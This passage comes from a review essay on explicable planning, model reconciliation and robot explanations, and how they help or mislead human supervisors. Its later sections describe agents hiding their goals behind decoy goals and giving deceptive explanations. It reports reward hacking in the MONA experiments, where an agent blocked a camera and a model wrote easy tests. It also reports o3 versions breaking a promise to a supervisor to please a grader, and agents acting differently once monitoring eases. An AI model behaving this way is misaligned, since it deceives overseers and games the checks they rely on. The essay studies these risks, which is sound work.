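All of these planners assume that the robot knows the observer's model. This was true in the rescue game because the researchers drew the players' maps, but a household robot would have to estimate the observer's model.

One response is to find an explanation that works for several possible observers, which *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) calls a conformant explanation. Suppose Fetch does not know whether the person has already heard that moving needs a lowered torso. Saying only that moving needs a tucked arm would satisfy someone who has not heard about the torso but confuse someone who has. If Fetch adds that tucking lowers the torso, the explanation works for both, though it needs one more correction.

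A robot can also wait for a question and infer the user's misunderstanding from it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm. When the user asks why the robot can't do something, a language model matches the words of the question to the robot's records. It checks whether the robot has a record of the object, whether the action is possible, whether the robot can currently detect the object, and which precondition is missing. A user who asks about a "greenish cup" might learn that the robot hasn't detected one.

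Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded scenes, running each three times. Its explanations were correct every time when the robot had failed to detect an object, and 79% of the time when a precondition was missing. Many of the mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records, such as a kitchen cabinet listed under its IKEA product name. Adding a short glossary raised accuracy on missing preconditions from 79% to 92%. They have not yet tested whether users find the explanations helpful. The system also only explains why an action is unavailable, which is easier than explaining why a whole plan is optimal.

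Their robot also accepts corrections. If it refuses to open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open, the user can say that it is closed, and the robot updates its model. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (Belle, 2025) gives a formal account of reconciliation that also allows this. The original method only changes the person's model, which would be a mistake when the person is right, as with the delivery robot's drinks. But accepting corrections also lets a mistaken person make the robot's model worse, as could have happened in the block tower study, where the robot had the weights right.

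The planners are also built on the assumption that people can find the optimal plan as reliably as a computer can, but the rescue players could not. They asked about plans that were already optimal on their own maps, and 20–25% of the time they failed to ask about plans that were not. The researchers attributed the unnecessary questions partly to the penalties for wrong answers, and the missed ones to the limits of human inference. Correcting a map does not help someone who has the right map and still can't see why one route is shorter. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of help, such as a simplified version of the problem or a demonstration of why a particular alternative fails. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, use language models to let people ask their own questions about a plan, for example about conflicting goals.

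### When to explain and what to say

A robot that explained every step would be tiresome. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about written scenarios with a kitchen robot. In one, the user asks the robot to move cups from a table to the dishwasher, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that someone wanted an explanation by 3.3. If someone had a 50% chance of wanting one, an extra point would raise it to about 77%.

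The researchers turned this into a simple rule. The robot keeps a list of the actions people expect after each action, explains itself when its next action is not on the list, and then adds that action to the list. The list is a very small version of the observer's model, and it needs no search. The rule relies on one explanation being enough.

Participants also rated different kinds of explanation. Explanations that gave the key circumstances behind an action averaged 4.4 out of 5, while a long list of the robot's beliefs averaged 3.9. Naming only the action scored about 1.5, and naming only the overall goal scored about 1.6. For the dishwasher, a key circumstance might be that the robot can't open the door with its hands full. This is a missing precondition, like the one Fetch had to explain.

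Goals scored low with the kitchen users, who had set the goal themselves. In Persiani and Hellström's (2025) *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, ten people who did not know a warehouse robot's goal tried to guess it as the robot described its plan one action at a time. When the robot began with the most informative actions, such as which object it would pick up, people guessed the goal correctly 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan. When it described its actions in order, they needed to hear almost all of it. In both studies, the useful explanation supplied what the person was missing.

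Neither experiment measured whether explanations help people act. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) measured this with directions that people wrote for each other. Fifty participants wrote 1,200 sets of directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps, and a program scored each set by simulating a listener who tries to follow it. When 150 other people followed a selection of the directions, each step up from bad to medium to good shortened their paths by about 3.7 moves. Once the researchers controlled for the program's score, the number of words predicted almost nothing about how helpful people found the directions. This casts some doubt on MEGA's use of explanation length as a measure of how hard an explanation is to understand, although directions to treasure differ from explanations of a robot's plan. A person may understand two corrections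 that are easy to picture with less effort than a single correction that is hard to picture.

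## What explicable behaviour does for human supervisors, and where it misleads them

A supervisor has to decide whether to let a plan continue, and a clever plan can look just like a faulty one. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training AI agents whose plans people can judge, gives the example of the 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A supervisor who stopped every apparent blunder would have stopped that move, but one who had learned to let apparent blunders pass would also let real ones through.

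Explicable behaviour helps supervisors by making an odd-looking plan a better sign of a fault. In an invented example, a robot makes 100 plans, of which 5 are faulty and look odd. If 30 of its sound plans also look odd, only one odd plan in seven is faulty, and the supervisor may stop checking odd plans carefully. If the robot chooses more familiar plans, so that only 5 sound ones look odd, half of the odd plans are faulty. This benefit depends on faulty plans still looking odd, which may not be the case when a robot plans to look normal.

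People seem to benefit from readable behaviour when they work alongside an AI agent. In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) ran experiments with roughly 1,000 online participants and found that agents did better in cooperative games when they accounted for what their human partner would infer about their goals. These participants only had to coordinate with the agent, whereas a supervisor also has to notice when it is wrong.

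### Earning trust before taking shortcuts

A robot that always behaves as its supervisor expects keeps giving up efficiency. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) proposed a robot that behaves explicably until its supervisor trusts it and then plans for efficiency.

The supervisor oversees a series of tasks and decides before each one whether to watch. The planner divides trust into levels and assumes that the supervisor watches less often at higher levels. A fully explicable plan raises trust by one level. A less explicable plan also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching, because they see only that the robot finished the job. If they are watching, trust stays the same or falls, and they may stop the robot before it reaches the goal. The expected cost of a plan is therefore:

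(1 − w) × cost if nobody watches + w × cost if the supervisor watches

Here w is the probability that the supervisor watches. Suppose the optimal plan has a cost of 20 if nobody watches and 200 if the supervisor watches, because the supervisor stops it and the task fails. An explicable plan has a cost of 50 either way. Ignoring the effect on later trust, the optimal plan has a lower expected cost when w is below 1/6. In most of the settings Zahedi and colleagues tried, the planner chose explicable plans at the lower two of four trust levels and optimal plans at the upper two.

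Seventy-nine people, almost all of them students in computing or engineering, played a ten-round game that tested this policy. The robot's map differed from the player's. In each round, the player could either watch the robot, with the option to stop it, or label pictures for 100 extra points. A completed task earned 100 points, a failed one lost 200, and stopping a wrong plan earned 50. One group saw the trust-aware robot, and the others saw a robot that was always explicable, always optimal, or a random mix of the two.

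On a scale from 0 to 1, trust ended at 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the always-optimal one. Both differences were statistically significant. Counting the robot's costs and the player's time spent watching, the average total was 156 for the trust-aware robot and 3,170 for the always-explicable one.

Nearly all of that saving comes from one task. In three of the four tasks, the explicable plans cost 8, 12 and 17, and the optimal plans 6, 6 and 8. In the fourth, which players reached only at the highest trust level, the explicable plan cost 500 and the optimal plan 19. The size of the saving therefore depends on the cost the researchers assigned to a single plan. The standard deviation they report for the always-explicable group, 4,045, is also larger than ten rounds at those costs could produce, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

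Using data from the other three groups, Zahedi and colleagues estimated that players watched the robot 72% of the time at the lowest trust level, then 64%, 52% and finally 23% at the highest. In this game, every plan available to the robot reached its goal, so players lost nothing by looking away and were always mistaken to stop it. The scoring also encouraged them to look away. Under the instructions, a player who labelled pictures gained 200 points if the robot succeeded and lost 100 if it failed, while one who watched and judged perfectly gained 100 or 50 respectively. A player who thought the robot was more than 60% likely to succeed could therefore expect more points from labelling.

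Zahedi and colleagues assume the robot's model is correct, but acknowledge that it won't always be. They suggest a penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, to keep the planner from building complete trust and encouraging automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine without checking it. They did not test this with people.

Even with a penalty, the supervisor comes to trust the robot by watching familiar plans, and then watches less just as it switches to unfamiliar ones. A good record on familiar plans is weak evidence that the robot has the right information for unfamiliar ones. Reduced monitoring is useful if someone has checked the robot's model in another way, but otherwise it is hazardous.

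### When the expected plan is unsafe

The supervisor may also overlook a hazard. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot that hands a box to a person. The person expects it at spot A, which is close to them but next to a cup. Spot B is farther away and clear. Spot A is fine if the cup is empty, but knocking over a full cup could cause an electric shock, and the person may not notice that it is full. A robot that gives enough weight to the person's expectations will use A even when the cup is full.

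Hanni and colleagues replace the weight with a safety bound. Their planner works with policies, which specify an action for every state, and judges each policy by its return, the total reward it can expect. A policy satisfies the bound if, from every state:

return in the robot's model ≥ δ × best possible return in that model

The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. The planner looks for a policy that satisfies the bound and has a high return in the observer's model, on the assumption that people expect whatever looks best to them. Suppose B is worth 100 to the robot, while A is worth 98 with an empty cup and 40 with a full one. At δ = 0.9 the robot must earn at least 90, so it uses A when the cup is empty and B when it is full.

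There may be no single best policy, because one can look better from some starting states and worse from others. The full solution is a Pareto set, which contains every safe policy that no other safe policy beats in one state without doing worse in another. Finding this set is slow. A small grid with 16 states to plan for and four actions in each has about 4.3 billion policies. At δ = 0.9, the exact search examined about 149,000 of them and took 90 minutes to find the three in the set. A greedy search found one of the three in about a second.

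The grid represents the edge of a cliff. The robot can walk along the edge safely, but the observer thinks it might slip and expects it to stay well back. With the bound, the robot chose a path in between. In a second simulation, an agent collected gold in a cave with a monster. The observer overestimated the danger and expected the agent to settle for one coin, but at δ = 0.9 it collected both coins and mostly kept its distance from the monster. In both simulations the observer was too cautious, so the bound limited wasted effort. Neither simulation tests the problem in the box example, where the observer misses a real danger.

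In a test with a physical robot, the person expected a napkin beside their plate and did not realise that the robot's arm could knock over a vase of water on the way. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin next to the vase, farther from the person. At δ = 0.85, it drove its base closer to the person and put the napkin by the plate. At δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first. The planner worked as its designers intended, but they did not ask people how explicable the results were.

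The bound limits lost return, and it limits danger only if unsafe behaviour also lowers the return in the robot's model. Hanni and colleagues state this assumption. It can fail because a rare disaster may lower the average return only slightly. If the best return is 100, a policy that earns 100 99% of the time and −500 otherwise averages 94, which passes at δ = 0.9. A tight bound could also rule out a safer plan with a lower return, such as the delivery robot's separate trips. The formula also needs positive returns. If a task has only penalties and the best return is −100, the bound requires at least −90, which no policy can achieve.

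*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) separates safety from efficiency and extends the approach to agents that learn. The agent maximises a surrogate reward for behaving as expected, while keeping its task return above one limit and its safety costs below another. The method aims to respect these limits both during and after learning.

In one simulation, the person did not know some areas were hazardous and thought the boxes in the way were fragile. An agent trained only on the task pushed a box aside. Agents trained on people's expectations, with or without the task reward, drove through the hazards. An agent using the new method did neither. In another test, a robot arm that followed expectations alone tipped over a bottle standing in for a glass. With the new method, the arm gently pushed it aside and put a cup where the person wanted it.

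The method controls safety costs only on average, so a single run can still exceed the limit. The researchers also assumed they already had the surrogate reward. More fundamentally, someone has to know about a danger before they can write a safety cost for it.

### Normal behaviour, wrong goal

Safety bounds rely on the robot's model to compensate for the observer's mistakes, so they do not help if the robot has the wrong model or the wrong goal. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a plan can be explicable even when the observer is wrong about the goal, because the agent may achieve the expected goal while pursuing another one. For example, a robot that closes the blinds to protect the carpet from sunlight looks the same as one that closes them to darken the room. The two behave differently only when something other than sunlight, such as a lamp, brightens the room.

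An agent can also use the observer's model to hide its goal. Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as the reverse of legibility, because the agent chooses behaviour that fits many possible goals instead of few. The agent can even make a decoy goal look more likely than the real one, or keep surprising actions out of sight. A supervisor who sees only the remaining actions might find a purpose for each and give the plan a perfect explicability score.

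Explanations can mislead in the same way. Model reconciliation forbids deliberate falsehoods, but its search would work without that rule. A robot standing at the window could claim that the blinds were jammed and the light switch was broken, and its plan would then look optimal. Even without deliberate deception, an explanation is false if the robot's model is wrong. A robot can also leave people misinformed without telling them anything, as the taxi did when its schedule encouraged them to keep believing that traffic was light.

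A mismatch in expectations can also help an agent discover that its instructions are wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor mixes up the switches and writes a reward for pressing the unsafe one, so an agent that does what the supervisor expects ends up in the unsafe state.

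Mechergui and Sreedharan use this case to prove that there may be no single "true" reward for an agent to recover. No reward for pressing a switch both looks right to the supervisor and produces the right result. The example depends on rewarding the press itself, since a reward for reaching the safe state would work in both models. It still shows why an agent should not assume that the reward means the same thing in its own model as in the supervisor's.

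The method tries to infer which outcomes the reward was meant to produce. It finds the policies that would be optimal in the supervisor's model, then treats states that all of them visit as possible goals and states that none of them visit as possible dangers. The agent searches its own model for a policy that reaches the possible goals and avoids the possible dangers. If it can't find one, it asks the supervisor about the states that cause the conflict. In the switch example, it doesn't need to ask. The supervisor's policy reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one, so the agent presses the other switch to do the same in its own model.

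On grids of up to 12 × 12 squares, the method needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of an earlier method for inferring the true reward violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But the new method was tested under ideal conditions, since it had the supervisor's model from the start and the researchers answered its questions from the correct list of goals and dangers. A real supervisor who saw the agent reach for the "wrong" switch might also stop it, so the agent would still need to explain itself.

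### Agents with no written model

Language-model agents, which act by generating text and using software tools, have no written list of preconditions and costs. Their behaviour comes from numerical weights learned in training, so nobody can compare their planning model with a supervisor's item by item or search for a minimally complete explanation. Developers can still influence which plans an agent learns.

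Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its present and future rewards together, so the agent can learn an early step that looks harmless and pays off later. Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains each step separately:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful a step will be later, and it must not depend on what actually happens next. The agent can still learn long plans if each step looks promising to the overseer.

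In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. In a second experiment, a simple grid-based agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and the task was supposed to end when a camera detected the first box going in. An agent that planned far ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both in, while the MONA agent pushed in one.

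This is the same kind of tradeoff as in explicable planning, because the agent gives up measured reward to stay with plans that a person can judge. Here, though, an overseer can approve a plan they would never have expected. The experiments also don't show how much performance is lost by giving up good plans, because the extra reward in both cases came from cheating. Farquhar and colleagues do expect a real loss, since they think a move like AlphaGo's move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025.

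The grid experiment shows that the quality of the overseer's judgement matters. When the overseer's approval was less accurate, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task reliably, but if it looked too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera.

MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to impress the overseer at each step. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to do whatever earns a high score from their grader, the automated process that evaluates their work. A model that optimises for a high score behaves identically to one that optimises for what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish them, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing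 the task and the company's leadership preferred honesty; the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
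| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

These versions came from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages don't describe the released model. The large increase is still good evidence that this kind of training can make a model more responsive to its grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, even on trivial choices like which quotation marks to use.

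The experiment is only analogous to the explicability tradeoff, because it did not measure how much efficiency a model gives up to meet expectations. It is closer to the example of the robot with the blinds, whose behaviour looks right until its two possible goals require different actions. It also raises the concern that if developers train a language model on a surrogate reward for expected behaviour, that reward becomes part of the model's grader, and the model might learn to behave explicably only where it expects to be scored. Højmark and colleagues did not test that case.

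A supervisor also cannot reliably find this out by telling a model what the grader wants and watching its choice. Højmark and colleagues used training documents partly because capable models may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.
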